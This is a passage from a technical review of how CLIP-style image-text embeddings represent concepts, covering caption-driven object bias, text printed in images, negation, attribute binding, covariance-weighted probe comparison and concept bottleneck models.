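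$$\text{MOAD} = \frac{1}{2|O|}\sum_{o\in O}\left(\text{sim}^+_o-\text{sim}^-_o\right)\;-\;\frac{1}{2|A|}\sum_{a\in A}\left(\text{sim}^+_a-\text{sim}^-_a\right)$$

Here O is a set of objects and A is a set of attributes. sim<sup>+</sup><sub>o</sub> is the average cosine between two images that both contain object o, and sim<sup>−</sup><sub>o</sub> is the average cosine between an image that contains it and one that doesn't. The attribute terms work the same way. If sharing an object raises the average cosine from 0.2 to 0.8 and sharing an attribute raises it from 0.45 to 0.55, the bias is 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25. Positive values mean that objects affect similarity more than attributes do. Most of the 98 contrastive models tested had positive values.

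### Changing the captions but not the images

That comparison doesn't show that captions cause the bias, since objects might be easier to see. Schrodi and colleagues therefore built a dataset in which they could change the captions without changing the images. It contains handwritten digits that vary in thickness, swelling, fractures, size and colour, with captions such as "5-large-yellow".

In one experiment, five small CLIP models were each trained on captions that always named one chosen factor, such as colour or thickness, and one other factor picked at random. Every model became biased towards the factor its captions always named, and the bias was larger in the image encoder than in the text encoder, as the explanation predicts.

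Another experiment separated the two kinds of frequency. The captions always named the digit, but named attributes just often enough for every word to appear in 10% of captions. For example, "swelling" applied to half of the images, so captions mentioned it for only a fifth of the images that had it. Although every word was equally common, the image encoder's bias towards digits was between 0.34 and 0.41, depending on the embedding size. When the captions named every factor every time, the bias fell to between 0.14 and 0.22. Some bias remained even though each attribute word was now more common than any digit word, possibly because the digit is more useful for matching. Knowing the digit rules out nine tenths of the wrong captions, while knowing whether it is swollen rules out only half.

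Schrodi and colleagues also varied the number of attributes in the captions from one to five, always naming the digit as well. With more attributes, the object bias and the modality gap shrank, and accuracy improved.

The test on real data used CLIP models trained on about nine million captioned web images from CC12M. One model got the full captions, one got a random half of each caption, and one got a random quarter, always as consecutive words. The model trained on full captions had a smaller gap and was clearly better at retrieval than the one trained on half captions. These runs support the explanation of the gap, but the evidence that fuller captions reduce object bias comes from the digit experiments.

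Schrodi and colleagues found no clear relation between object bias and attribute accuracy across the 98 models. Models trained on larger datasets were less biased. Models that were better at recognising objects also tended to be better at recognising attributes.

The bias measure, MOAD, captures how much a concept contributes to the overall similarity between images. A concept that contributes little can still be read accurately along the right direction, but a text-derived probe's direction may be slightly wrong. For example, if images vary ten times as much along "apple" as along "red", and the direction for "red" also points a tenth as strongly towards "apple", then apples and redness will contribute equally to the variation in the probe's score. The direction for a concept that captions rarely mention therefore has to be more precise than the direction for one they nearly always mention.

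### Captions that copy printed words

Printed text is a special case of caption presence bias. A photo of a book cover often has the title as its caption, and a product photo often has the brand name. In *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, Lin, He and colleagues (2023) ran a text-reading system on the images in LAION-2B and found printed text in 54.6% of them. In a third of all the images, at least one printed word also appeared in the caption. About 15% of all caption words were printed in the image, or 30% if near-matches in spelling count.

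LAION-2B's filtering probably made captions that copy printed text more common. Its creators used OpenAI's CLIP to discard image-caption pairs with a cosine similarity below 0.28, and CLIP scores such captions highly. Lin and colleagues measured the effect by painting over the text in images. The average score for images with text fell from 0.336 to 0.297 when they removed all of it. Painting over areas chosen from the text positions in other images lowered the score only to 0.326, so damage to the picture explains only a small part of the drop. In CC12M, whose creators did not filter with CLIP, only 17% of caption words appeared as text in the image, counting near-matches.

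Lin and colleagues then trained models on different selections of three million pairs from LAION-2B. These are the zero-shot ImageNet accuracies with a ResNet-50 image encoder:

| Training pairs | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random sample | 20.4% |
| No text in the image | 22.8% |
| Text in the image, but none of it in the caption | 19.3% |
| At least half of the caption's words in the image | 2.1% |
| All of the caption's words in the image | 1.2% |

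Printed text in the images did little harm by itself. The harm came from captions that repeated it, because a model can match such pairs by reading and needs to learn nothing about what the objects look like. (Captions that consist entirely of copied words also tend to be short, which may account for some of the drop.)

The phrase "a photo of an apple" occurs in training with pictures of the fruit and with pictures of the word, so its embedding should score highly on both. An "apple" probe built from this embedding can give a false positive on a card with "apple" printed on it, and a false negative on an apple with another word stuck to it. In a 2021 demonstration, a paper label reading "iPod" led CLIP to classify an apple as an iPod.

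Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022), in *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, showed that the confusion is partly inside the image encoder. They classified photos without the text encoder by comparing each photo's embedding with image embeddings of pictures of the class names, so that a photo of a playground had to match a picture of the word "playground". This classified 15.6% of photos correctly among 365 kinds of places and 10.6% among the 1,000 ImageNet classes, where guessing would get 0.3% and 0.1%. Ordinary zero-shot classification, which uses text embeddings of the class names, reached 37% and 57%. Written and depicted concepts therefore share some of their representation, but far less than text and image embeddings of the same concept do.

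### Separating written from depicted concepts

CLIP can also match pictures of nonsense strings to the strings themselves. Materzyńska and colleagues tested 20,000 random strings, and CLIP picked the right string for 62% of the pictures, compared with 76% for real words. Nonsense strings have no meaning, so the encoder must represent spelling separately from meaning, and it might be possible to remove that representation.

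*Disentangling Visual and Written Concepts in CLIP* trains a matrix that projects CLIP's 512-dimensional embeddings onto fewer dimensions, in two versions. The "forget to spell" version keeps photos close to their class names and to copies of themselves with a word printed on top, and pushes pictures of words away from the corresponding text. The "learn to spell" version does roughly the reverse, and it worked best with 64 dimensions. A term in the loss keeps the matrix close to orthogonal. Without that term, the projection destroyed much of the other information in the embeddings.

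The "forget to spell" projection raised accuracy from 49.4 to 77.2% on 180 photos of objects with misleading labels attached, but lowered it from 56.7 to 50.4% on ordinary ImageNet photos.

More recent methods change the image encoder's internal computation instead. *Dyslexify* (2025) printed the name of a wrong class on each photo and trained linear probes to recover that name. The probes were more than 99% accurate at the final layer of every CLIP model tested. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) found that some attention heads, the components that move information between parts of an image, mostly represent written words, while others mostly represent what the image depicts. Reducing the first group's attention to areas of text improved accuracy on photos with misleading text by up to 46.9% across five CLIP variants, and lowered accuracy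 on ordinary photos by less than 1%.

Filtering the training data also works, but it may reduce accuracy. Lin and colleagues trained a CLIP model on 100 million pairs from which they had removed all images with detectable text. Its average similarity between a picture of a word and the word itself was 0.163, compared with 0.317 for OpenAI's model. Its ImageNet accuracy was 52.6%, compared with 63.3%, though OpenAI's model had four times as much training data.

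Whether to remove written words depends on the concept. They cause errors for "apple", but they are part of what makes the label correct for "stop sign" or a brand name. An analyst can measure how much a probe relies on them by scoring pictures of the word alone, the object alone, and the object with a different word attached.

### Longer and synthetic captions

If captions determine which concepts an encoder represents strongly, training on fuller captions should help text-derived probes find more concepts. The most likely additions are colours, sizes, locations and relationships between objects, which short captions leave out, according to *FineLIP* (2025).

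CLIP's text encoder accepts at most 77 tokens (words or pieces of words), so using long captions requires changing the model. The common solution, from a model called Long-CLIP, raises the limit to 248 tokens. It keeps the numerical codes that mark the first 20 token positions and stretches the rest. People rarely write long captions, so researchers usually generate them with models that describe images. *Role-SynthCLIP* (2025) trains on several such captions per image, averaging more than 90 words, and changes the loss so that all of them count as correct matches. In the apple example, at least one caption is then more likely to mention the colour.

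Longer captions name more details but don't force the model to tell similar images apart. *VITRIX-CLIPIN* (2025) therefore combines them with pairs of images that differ in one detail, one from before a requested edit and one from after it. The combination improved fine-grained recognition more than either kind of data did alone. It also improved results on MMVP, a test made from pairs of visibly different images that CLIP represents as nearly the same.

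*β-CLIP* (2025) describes earlier work in which training on long captions improved retrieval with long texts but worsened it with short ones, a loss that extra trainable tokens partly reversed. Most text-derived probes are short phrases, so a model that represents more detail could still be harder to probe. *Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports a similar but smaller trade-off, in which more training steps on newly captioned LAION images improved results on a test of how words combine but slightly worsened classification.

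The second problem is that synthetic captions may contain biases and invented details, as *Aligning Forest and Trees in Images & Long Captions* (2026) warns. If a captioning model always mentions lighting but never damage, for example, an encoder trained on its captions would probably represent lighting more strongly than damage. Synthetic captions can therefore change the caption presence bias without removing it, and an analyst would need to know what the captioning model tends to mention.

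### Negation

Captions almost never mention what is missing from an image. *Know "No" Better* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found negation words in only 0.7% of the 414 million captions in LAION-400M, and many of those had nothing to do with the picture, such as a caption for a photo of ribs saying that the cook "will NOT fail". The paper also tested CLIP on 40 facial attributes, using pairs of phrases such as "a person wearing glasses" and "a person not wearing glasses". CLIP picked the correct phrase 60.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

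Harder tests give much worse results. In *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025) had models choose one of four descriptions for each image. On one set of photos, CLIP got 82% right when the correct description said what the image included, but only 3% when it said what the image did not include. That is far below the 25% expected from guessing, because CLIP gives a photo of a dog a high score for a wrong description such as "This image does not include a dog". Larger models and SigLIP did no better. The accuracy of two medical models fell by 16 and 33 percentage points when the question about a chest X-ray changed from which condition it showed to whether it showed lung opacity.

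The most direct test of a "no dog" probe is whether it ranks images without dogs first. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (Alshehri, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that CLIP ranks images for "a dog" and "no dog" almost identically, with an average rank correlation of 0.94 across object categories. For "no dog", an image without a dog outranked an image with one only 11% of the time.

The text encoder does register the negation. Quantmeyer (2024), in *How and where does CLIP process negation?*, located parts of the encoder that process negation. *Not Just What's There* (2026) found that the embeddings of a sentence and its negation lie close together but look separable. Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026), in *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*, trained a linear classifier on 4,000 captions and their negated versions. The classifier distinguished the two with at least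 99% accuracy in an intermediate layer of three CLIP models.

Alshehri and colleagues explain why negation has so little effect on the score. They split the embedding of "no dog" into a part that lies along the embedding of "a dog" and a remainder perpendicular to it. The remainder alone ranks images in the right order 68% of the time, but its contribution to the score varies much less from image to image, so the part along "a dog" determines the ranking. Making the remainder larger raised the success rate from 12% to about 66%. The same method failed for "neither a cat nor a dog", because the remainder for that phrase gives higher scores to images that contain the animals.

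Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Know-Thy-Not*, argue that training could not be expected to produce anything better. Take the query "a cat without a dog" and two images that differ only in whether a dog is present. Let α be the strength of "dog" in the second image and β the query's coordinate along "dog". Then

$$\text{score}(\text{cat only}) - \text{score}(\text{cat and dog}) = -\alpha\beta$$

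Since α is positive, the right image ranks first only if β is negative. But by the same reasoning as in the apple example, the text query's embedding best fits its matching images when it points along their average. Those images contain no dog, so their average coordinate along "dog" is zero. The best β is therefore also zero, which means that the presence of a dog doesn't lower an image's score.

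This shows that matching pairs do not push β to be negative, but it does not rule out expressing a negation with a single vector. For example, the direction "cat" minus "dog" has a negative coordinate along "dog", and an analyst can compute it without any training. The argument also leaves out the part of the loss that pushes mismatched pairs apart. Kim, Choi and colleagues reply that even training with deliberately chosen wrong matches mostly teaches the model a general response to negation words that isn't tied to the excluded concept.

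They tested several models, including newer ones, on image collections they built in which every image contains the wanted object and some also contain the excluded one. They scored how well each model ranked the images without the excluded object first, on a scale from 0 to 100. The largest SigLIP 2 model scored 61.5, slightly below a small CLIP model's 63.2. Removing the excluded concept's direction from the query raised SigLIP 2's score to 78.6. Also adding a penalty for images in which the excluded object scores higher than the wanted one raised it to 87.1.

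Training on captions that state absences helps somewhat. Park and colleagues had a language model suggest objects that would be plausible in each scene, used an image-reading model to check that they were missing, and added their absence to the caption. After fine-tuning on these and similar captions, a large CLIP model chose correctly between "there is" and "there is no" 79.6% of the time, up from 66.9%, without doing worse on ImageNet. For a smaller model, plausible absent objects worked better than random ones.

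But a model that gets better at choosing between two texts for an image doesn't necessarily provide a usable probe. Alshehri and colleagues tested five CLIP models fine-tuned for negation or sentence structure, including the one from Park and colleagues. For queries such as "no dog", the models still ranked images in the right order only 9 to 19% of the time. Raising the scores of negated texts by the same amount on every image can improve the choice between two texts, but it doesn't change how one text ranks the images.

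Scoring images for a concept and reversing the ranking is a much safer way to find images without it than scoring them for a negated phrase such as "without a beard". With CLIP, the reversed ranking put the images in the right order 88.7% of the time. When a probe contrasts a concept with its opposite, a word for something visible, such as "clean-shaven", is also better than the negated phrase because captions are more likely to use it.

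## Concepts the image embedding holds but text directions miss

The text encoder represents "a dog" and its negation, "no dog", differently, but the difference hardly affects the score. Text-derived directions also miss attribute binding, which is the link between an attribute and its object, such as which of two fruits in a photo is yellow. Here too, the image embedding contains the missing information, and a linear probe can read it.

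### The purple lemon

Yamada, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *When are Lemons Purple?*, made 494 pictures that each show two different fruits or vegetables side by side. They completed the sentence "In this picture, the color of the lemon is" with each of five colours and recorded which version CLIP scored highest. With one object per picture, the top-scoring colour was correct 92.9% of the time. With two objects, it was correct only 1.1% of the time, far below the 20% expected from guessing, and 93.2% of the time it was the colour of the other object, such as purple for a lemon next to an eggplant.

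This is called concept association bias. CLIP seems to treat both the image and the text as unordered bags of concepts, and "lemon" already implies yellow. Adding "yellow" to the text therefore does little to improve its match with the image, while adding "purple" partly accounts for the eggplant in the image.

Two coordinates are enough to show the effect. The first stands for everything associated with lemons, including yellow, and the second for everything associated with eggplants, including purple. The picture is (0.71, 0.71), "yellow lemon" is (1, 0) and "purple lemon" is (0.71, 0.71). The wrong caption, "purple lemon", scores 1.00, and the right one scores 0.71. Without rescaling to length one, "lemon" plus "yellow" would be (2, 0) and "lemon" plus "purple" would be (1, 1), and the captions would tie because both have a dot product of 1.41 with the picture. In this example, the rescaling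 penalises a caption for covering the same concept twice.

If this explanation is right, the preference should disappear when the colours are not associated with the objects. Yamada and colleagues generated pictures of fruit and vegetables in unnatural colours, such as a red lemon and a green eggplant. CLIP picked the right colour 43.6% of the time and the other object's colour 51.7% of the time. So it usually picked a colour that was in the picture, but it had almost no ability to tell which object had that colour.

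They also tested other models on the natural colours. To calculate their bias score, they take the share of answers that name the other object's colour, subtract the share that name the right one, add one, and halve the result. The score runs from 0 (always right) to 1 (always the other object's colour).

| Model | Right colour | Other object's colour | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 1.1% | 93.2% | 0.96 |
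| BLIP, contrastive output | 8.6% | 87.9% | 0.90 |
| BLIP, caption-writing output | 43.8% | 47.1% | 0.52 |
| BLIP-2 with a language model | 60.4% | 37.7% | 0.39 |
| OFA, trained only to predict the next token | 85.5% | 7.8% | 0.11 |

The two BLIP rows come from one model with two kinds of output, so differences in training data probably don't explain the gap between them. The contrastive output compares a finished image vector with a finished text vector, while the caption-writing output processes the image and the words together. All of these models date from 2021 to 2023.

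A model can get a low bias score without binding colours to objects. When Yamada and colleagues added a layer that processes CLIP's image and text embeddings together and trained it to answer questions about photos, the bias score fell to 0.37. But the new model had mostly learned which colours fruits usually have. On the unnatural colours, it was right only 21.6% of the time, and about 71% of its answers named a colour that neither object had.

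### Swapped captions and linear probes

Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally*, object to testing a picture of two objects with a caption that names only one. CLIP's training rewards the caption that best fits the whole image. For a picture of a yellow sphere and a red cube, "yellow cube" may be a better match than the correct "yellow sphere", because it mentions something from each object. They therefore used captions that name both objects and differ only in which color goes with which shape, such as "yellow sphere and red cube" and "red sphere and yellow cube".

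Koishigarina and colleagues ran this test on three sets of computer-generated scenes. CLEVR shows cubes, spheres and cylinders in eight colours. PUG:SPAR shows pairs of animals in which the left one is always blue or grass-textured and the right one is always red or stone-textured, so the attribute depends on position. They built PUG:SPARE to remove this shortcut, with 12 animals in eight colours that vary independently of position.

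They then trained linear probes on the frozen embeddings of images or of captions. Each probe is responsible for one object, for example the cube, and predicts its colour from the embedding of the whole scene. These are the results for CLIP ViT-L/14:

| Scenes | Choosing between the two captions | Probe on images | Probe on captions | Guessing (probes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | 0.56 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.12 |
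| PUG:SPAR | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.25 |
| PUG:SPARE | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.12 |

The probes' test scenes contained pairs of coloured objects that never appeared together in the training scenes. For a test scene with a brown cube and a red cylinder, the training scenes would normally include brown cubes, but never with a red cylinder. The PUG:SPARE row is the best evidence, because a probe on PUG:SPAR could do well by detecting which side the animal is on.

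The caption test has two options and the probe test has four or eight. This difference makes the contrast stronger, because a probe that ranks the right colour above seven others also ranks it above the one wrong colour in a swapped caption.

Accuracy on images fell from about 0.9 for scenes with two objects to about 0.6 for scenes with ten, while accuracy on captions stayed above 0.8. One likely reason is that a caption has separate words for each object, while objects in an image can overlap.

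Another experiment tested whether binding survives in clutter. The images contained many green spheres and red cubes, and half of them also contained a single red sphere. Nothing but the combination of colour and shape distinguishes that sphere. A linear classifier on CLIP's image embeddings detected it with more than 80% accuracy in scenes of up to 35 objects, and a version with coloured letters gave similar results. Captions describing the two kinds of scene did no better than guessing. (A bag of concepts with exact counts could also solve the task, since the extra sphere adds one to the number of red things and one to the number of spheres, but it would have to count dozens of objects precisely.)

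### A trained probe against an untrained caption

The difference between 0.95 and 0.50 shows only that the image embedding contains information the caption match doesn't use. It doesn't measure how much worse words are than images, because only the probe learns from labelled scenes. Even that first conclusion needs a control, because a linear classifier with hundreds of coordinates may find a pattern in almost any embedding.

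Koishigarina and colleagues therefore trained new encoders from scratch to report which colours a CLEVR scene contains, without linking them to objects. Probes on these bag-of-words encoders reached 0.66 on images, compared with 0.96 for CLIP. If an embedding stored only the colours, a probe should get about 0.56, because the two objects share a colour in one scene out of eight and the probe could guess between two colours in the rest. So the new encoders preserved a little binding even though they weren't trained to. They preserved far more in text, where probes reached 0.85. This makes CLIP's perfect score on captions less impressive.

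Untrained encoders also preserve binding. Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, found that probes on randomly initialised encoders identified the right coloured object 71% of the time for images and 60% for text, compared with 96% and 100% for CLIP. A random network scrambles its input but doesn't necessarily destroy the information in it, so much of a probe's accuracy on simple scenes may not come from CLIP's training. The search for a red sphere is better evidence that training contributes, because an untrained CLIP model did no better than chance on it.

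### Where the two encoders disagree

Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh explain how a probe can succeed where a caption fails. They found that the embedding of a scene is approximately a sum of one vector per object, and that each object's vector is approximately a sum of its concepts. Suppose the sum of concepts were exact. A red cube with a blue sphere would then have the embedding

red + cube + blue + sphere,

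and so would a blue cube with a red sphere. Binding has to be in whatever remains after subtracting the concepts, a remainder that is specific to "red cube" or "blue cube".

In CLIP this remainder is small. On PUG:SPARE, sums of concept vectors explained up to 71% of the variation among image embeddings, and sums of object vectors up to 84%. For text embeddings, the figures were 84% and 92%. When Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh subtracted the concept vectors from image embeddings, probe accuracy fell from 94% to 5% for separate concepts, but only from 96% to 85% for coloured objects. Subtracting the object vectors reduced both accuracies to 2% or less.

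The caption test depends entirely on these remainders. Let x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub> be the image embeddings of the two scenes, and t<sub>1</sub> and t<sub>2</sub> the embeddings of their captions. The margin by which the right caption wins, added up over both images, is

$$(x_1\cdot t_1 - x_1\cdot t_2)+(x_2\cdot t_2-x_2\cdot t_1)=(x_1-x_2)\cdot(t_1-t_2)$$

The concepts cancel in both differences, leaving only image remainders in one and text remainders in the other. If the two differences are perpendicular, the total margin is zero and CLIP can do no better than guess, even if each encoder represents the binding clearly.

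CLIP's training does little to align the parts of the image and text embeddings that remain beyond the bag of concepts. A batch of web captions rarely contains two captions with the same words in a different arrangement, so matching bags of concepts is usually enough to find the right caption. Many captions also omit the attributes altogether, a caption presence bias that makes the problem worse.

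### A linear map that repairs the text side

If both encoders represent binding but along different directions, a linear map, such as a rotation, could align them. Koishigarina and colleagues replaced the score x · t with x · At, where A is a square matrix that starts as the identity. They kept both encoders frozen and trained A with CLIP's usual loss on matching images and captions, adding swapped captions as wrong answers.

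The map raised accuracy at choosing between the two captions on test scenes to 0.95 on CLEVR, 0.97 on PUG:SPAR and 0.94 on PUG:SPARE. It has about 590,000 trainable parameters, compared with 428 million in CLIP. Training without the swapped captions gave similar accuracies of 0.95, 0.97 and 0.90, probably because the other captions in each batch already combined the same few colours and objects in different ways.

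The map also raised the cosine similarity between the weights of image-trained and text-trained probes, from 0.20 to 0.75 on CLEVR, from 0.18 to 0.78 on PUG:SPAR and from 0.09 to 0.65 on PUG:SPARE. The distance between the mean image and text embeddings shrank on the animal scenes but grew slightly on CLEVR, where binding improved just as clearly, so closing the modality gap doesn't explain the improvement.

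Results on real photographs were weaker. On ARO, a benchmark of altered captions, a map trained on COCO raised a smaller CLIP model's accuracy from 63 to 82% for relations between objects but only from 63 to 69% for attributes. Retraining all of the model's weights on COCO raised attribute accuracy to 71%. The map also lowered zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet from 56 to 46%, while a map trained on a larger set of web images lowered it to 51%. A direction corrected for scenes with several objects can therefore work less well for identifying a single object.

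The repaired direction may not be defined by language alone. The analyst still starts from a phrase and needs no labelled images of the concept, but the matrix A is learned from pairs of images and captions, and those captions act as labels. CLEVR has only 192 combinations of two coloured objects, fewer than the 768 coordinates of the embedding, so A has enough freedom to map many of the training captions to their images. Only its performance on concepts absent from those pairs can show that the direction comes from the words rather than from the training pairs.

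The map fails that test. Koishigarina and colleagues also trained it on an earlier dataset that excludes whole combinations, such as "brown cube", from training. Accuracy on the held-out combinations was 1.29%. When they reshuffled the same data so that every combination appeared in training, it was 94.3%. For attribute binding, then, the repaired direction is better described as an image-derived direction with a verbal label. It saves the analyst from labelling images only if suitable captioned images already exist.

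An analysis by Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh suggests why. They trained small networks to predict CLIP's embedding of a scene from a list of the objects' colours and shapes, then tested them on scenes made of held-out objects. Once training covered enough objects, the predicted embeddings contained the right concepts with over 80% accuracy, but for image embeddings the predictions never identified more than 20% of the objects themselves. CLIP seems to store a separate remainder for each combination of colour and shape instead of following a general rule, so the embeddings of "red cube" and "blue sphere" aren't enough to predict the embedding of "brown cube".

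Some repairs avoid paired images. *ABE-CLIP* (2025) shifts each object word's embedding towards its own attribute and away from the other attributes in the caption, then matches words to image patches. This approach stays closer to language because it requires no fitting to images of the concept. But it replaces the single direction with a set of local comparisons, so an analyst can't use it as an ordinary text-derived probe.

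### Measuring agreement between directions

The cosines of 0.09 to 0.20 between image-trained and text-trained probes may understate how much the probes have in common. Plain cosine treats all coordinates equally, but a probe's weight on a coordinate that barely varies has almost no effect on its scores.

For example, suppose the first coordinate of the embeddings has a variance of 100, the second has a variance of 1, and the two are uncorrelated. Probes with directions (1, 3) and (1, −3) then produce scores with a correlation of 0.83 across the data, because both scores depend mainly on the first coordinate, even though the directions' cosine of −0.8 suggests they are nearly opposite.

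That correlation is the covariance-weighted cosine, also known as Mahalanobis cosine similarity. For directions w<sub>A</sub> and w<sub>B</sub>, and the covariance matrix Σ of the data on which the probes will run, it is

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A,w_B)=\frac{w_A^\top\Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top\Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top\Sigma\, w_B}}$$

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) used the weighted cosine to compare probes that detect false statements in Llama-3.3-70B, a language model. They trained a probe on one kind of statement, tested it on another, and measured how well its similarity to a probe trained on the second kind predicted its performance. The weighted cosine explained 98% of the variance in performance, and the plain cosine explained 56%. The activations had 8,192 coordinates but varied substantially along fewer than 100 directions, so most of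 the coordinates added only noise to the plain cosine.

*Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) extended the result to three language models and 24 datasets. The weighted cosine had an R² above 0.93 in every condition, while the plain cosine's ranged from 0.06 to 0.72. The paper also proves why the relation is nearly linear. Let s be the distance between the two classes' average scores, divided by the typical spread of scores within a class. If the classes are equally common and their scores are normally distributed, a random positive example outscores a random negative one with probability Φ(s/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the best possible probe separates the classes very well, the weighted cosine with that probe is close to s/√(4 + s²). Both quantities level off in a similar way as s grows, so plotting one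 against the other gives nearly a straight line. At s = 1 the weighted cosine is 0.45 and the probability of a correct ranking is 0.76. At s = 2 they are 0.71 and 0.92.

The relation weakens when these conditions fail. R² fell to 0.79 when the reference was a difference of average activations instead of a trained classifier. In simulations, it fell to 0.84 when the classes were very unequal in size and to 0.67 when they overlapped heavily. Computing the measure also requires labelled data from the target domain. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte tested only language models, so how well the measure predicts transfer between text and images is unknown.

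Plain cosine is sufficient in some cases. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) analyses a probe that separates red squares from red circles and is then applied to blue ones. The probe points from the average red circle to the average red square. Along this direction, the distance between the average blue circle and the average blue square is their full distance multiplied by the plain cosine between the red and blue shape directions. Accuracy also depends on how widely the blue shapes vary along the probe, which the plain cosine doesn't measure.

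Koishigarina and colleagues report only plain cosines, so part of the disagreement they found could lie in coordinates that barely vary. The captions did no better than guessing, which is independent evidence of a real mismatch, but that result concerns caption embeddings rather than the weights of text-trained probes. A direct test would apply the text-trained "cube" probe to centred image embeddings and count how often it correctly predicts the cube's colour.

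A weakness of the weighted cosine is that it depends on the images in the collection. If stripes and savannah grass always appear together in those images, their directions will have a high weighted cosine. It therefore measures whether two directions detect the same images, and provides little information about specificity or causal effect. The plain cosine may still be informative for steering, which adds the whole vector to a model's activations, including the coordinates that barely vary in the data.

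### Comparing images with images

The reference in these comparisons comes from image embeddings, but CLIP's loss never compares two images. In *Cross the Gap*, Mistretta, Baldrati and colleagues (2025) argue that this leaves distances within one modality poorly calibrated, which they call intra-modal misalignment. Two images at a distance r from the same caption could be anywhere from identical to 2r apart, and a loss based only on their distances to that caption would be the same either way.

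To test this, they turned each query image into text by optimising an artificial word until the embedding of "a photo of" followed by that word was as close as possible to the image's embedding. They then used the text embedding to search for similar images. This worked better than comparing the image embeddings directly and, together with the reverse method for texts, improved results on more than fifteen datasets. Adding a comparison between images to the training loss reduced the problem. *IsoCLIP* (2026) analyses CLIP's final projection layers and supports this view, finding that the loss contains no interactions between different images.

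Herzog and Wang (2026) reply in *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP* that an image's similarity to one caption doesn't determine its embedding, but its similarities to enough captions do. In a space with d coordinates, similarities to d linearly independent texts determine each image embedding exactly, and therefore all distances between images. The geometry is correct, but if the texts lie close together, as they do in CLIP, small errors in the similarities can become large errors in the image embedding. The argument therefore doesn't show that training calibrates the distances between images well.

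Herzog and Wang's experiments are more persuasive. On an easy collection of cat and dog images, searching with words gave a retrieval score of 99.3 out of 100, and searching with an example image gave 87.1. DINOv2 and DINOv3, which learn from images alone, scored 81.8 and 84.3 with an example image. Since these models share the weakness, a missing image-image term can't explain it. Herzog and Wang attribute it to ambiguity. A photo of a dog on a sofa resembles other dogs, but also cats on sofas, and nothing in the query shows which resemblance counts. Turning the image into one artificial word may help simply because it discards details such as the sofa.

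This matters less for an image-derived direction than for a single image, because the classifier learns from labelled examples which difference is relevant. With 16 examples per class, a classifier on CLIP's image embeddings separated cats from dogs with 99.7% accuracy. But nearest-neighbour comparisons between images can make an embedding seem to lack a concept that a trained probe would easily detect.

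### What one set of probes needs

A text-derived probe has to work across combinations of concepts. For example, the common picture of a cat on a person and the rare one of a person on a cat should both score highly on the direction for "a photo of a person". Uselis, Dittadi and Oh asked what geometry image embeddings need for this. They set three requirements for linear probes: the space has room for every combination of concepts, probes trained on some combinations work on all of them, and the choice of training combinations doesn't change the predicted probabilities.

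They prove that, for concepts with two values and probes trained in the standard way, these requirements force the embedding of each image to be a sum of one vector per concept:

$$z=\sum_{i=1}^{k}u_{i,c_i}$$

Here c<sub>i</sub> is the value of concept i, such as "red" for colour. Changing the value of one concept must also shift the embedding in a direction perpendicular to the shift for every other concept. The proof uses the tendency of gradient descent to move a classifier towards the boundary with the widest margin. For that boundary to stay the same whichever combinations of values were in the training set, changing an object from red to blue must shift every embedding by the same vector. The colour probe points along that vector, and changing the shape must not affect the probe's score, so the colour and shape shifts must be perpendicular.

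Existing models only partly meet these conditions. Across CLIP, SigLIP and DINO, sums of concept vectors explained roughly 40 to 60% of the variation relevant to the probes, compared with 12 to 42% in an untrained encoder. The average similarity between shifts was 0.53 to 0.55 within a concept and 0.09 to 0.12 across concepts. Models closer to the ideal geometry were also more accurate on unseen combinations, with both text-derived and trained probes.

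The number of coordinates also limits the use of a single cut-off. For k concepts with n values each, giving every matching probe one fixed score and every non-matching probe another requires at least 1 + k(n − 1) coordinates, while correct rankings require only k. An embedding with 768 coordinates could give these fixed scores for at most 85 concepts with ten values each, far fewer than people have words for.

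The ideal geometry is also a problem for binding, because an embedding that is purely a sum of concepts gives the same vector to a scene and to the same scene with attributes swapped between objects. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh note that their description of an image as a list of concepts doesn't capture which attributes belong to which objects. A model needs an additional component to represent binding, and that component has to follow a rule for text-derived probes to work on new combinations.

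Contrastive training can produce such a rule. Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh trained pairs of encoders from scratch on synthetic scenes and tested them on objects absent from training. With 400 possible objects, the encoders recognised new ones reliably after training on about half. With 125,000 possible objects, accuracy rose from below chance to nearly perfect as the share used in training increased from 30 to 40%. The successful models combined concepts by multiplication as well as addition, so "red" and "cube" together contributed something that neither did alone. The same multiplicative formula recovered almost no objects from the embeddings of CLIP or DINOv2.

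With current CLIP models, a direction for "red" is much more reliable than a direction for "red cube", which may score a blue cube next to a red sphere as highly as a red cube next to a blue sphere. This error can only appear in images with more than one object, and testing on pairs of scenes with swapped attributes reveals it quickly.

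## High scores for absent concepts, and concept leakage

A text-derived probe can link a colour in an image to the wrong object. It can also give a high score to a concept that is missing from the image, because the image shows things that usually go with it. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues, 2025) calls this concept hallucination. For example, "tail" may score highly on a photo of a cat whose tail is out of the frame. Such errors matter most in models that present concept scores as the reasons for a decision.

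### How CLIP scores replace human labels

A concept bottleneck model is a classifier that computes scores for named concepts, then predicts the label from those scores alone. To identify a bird, it might score "long tail", "black wings" and a hundred other concepts, then apply a linear layer with one weight for each pair of concept and species. The weights show how much each concept contributed to the prediction. A user can also correct a wrong score and see how the prediction changes, which researchers call an intervention.

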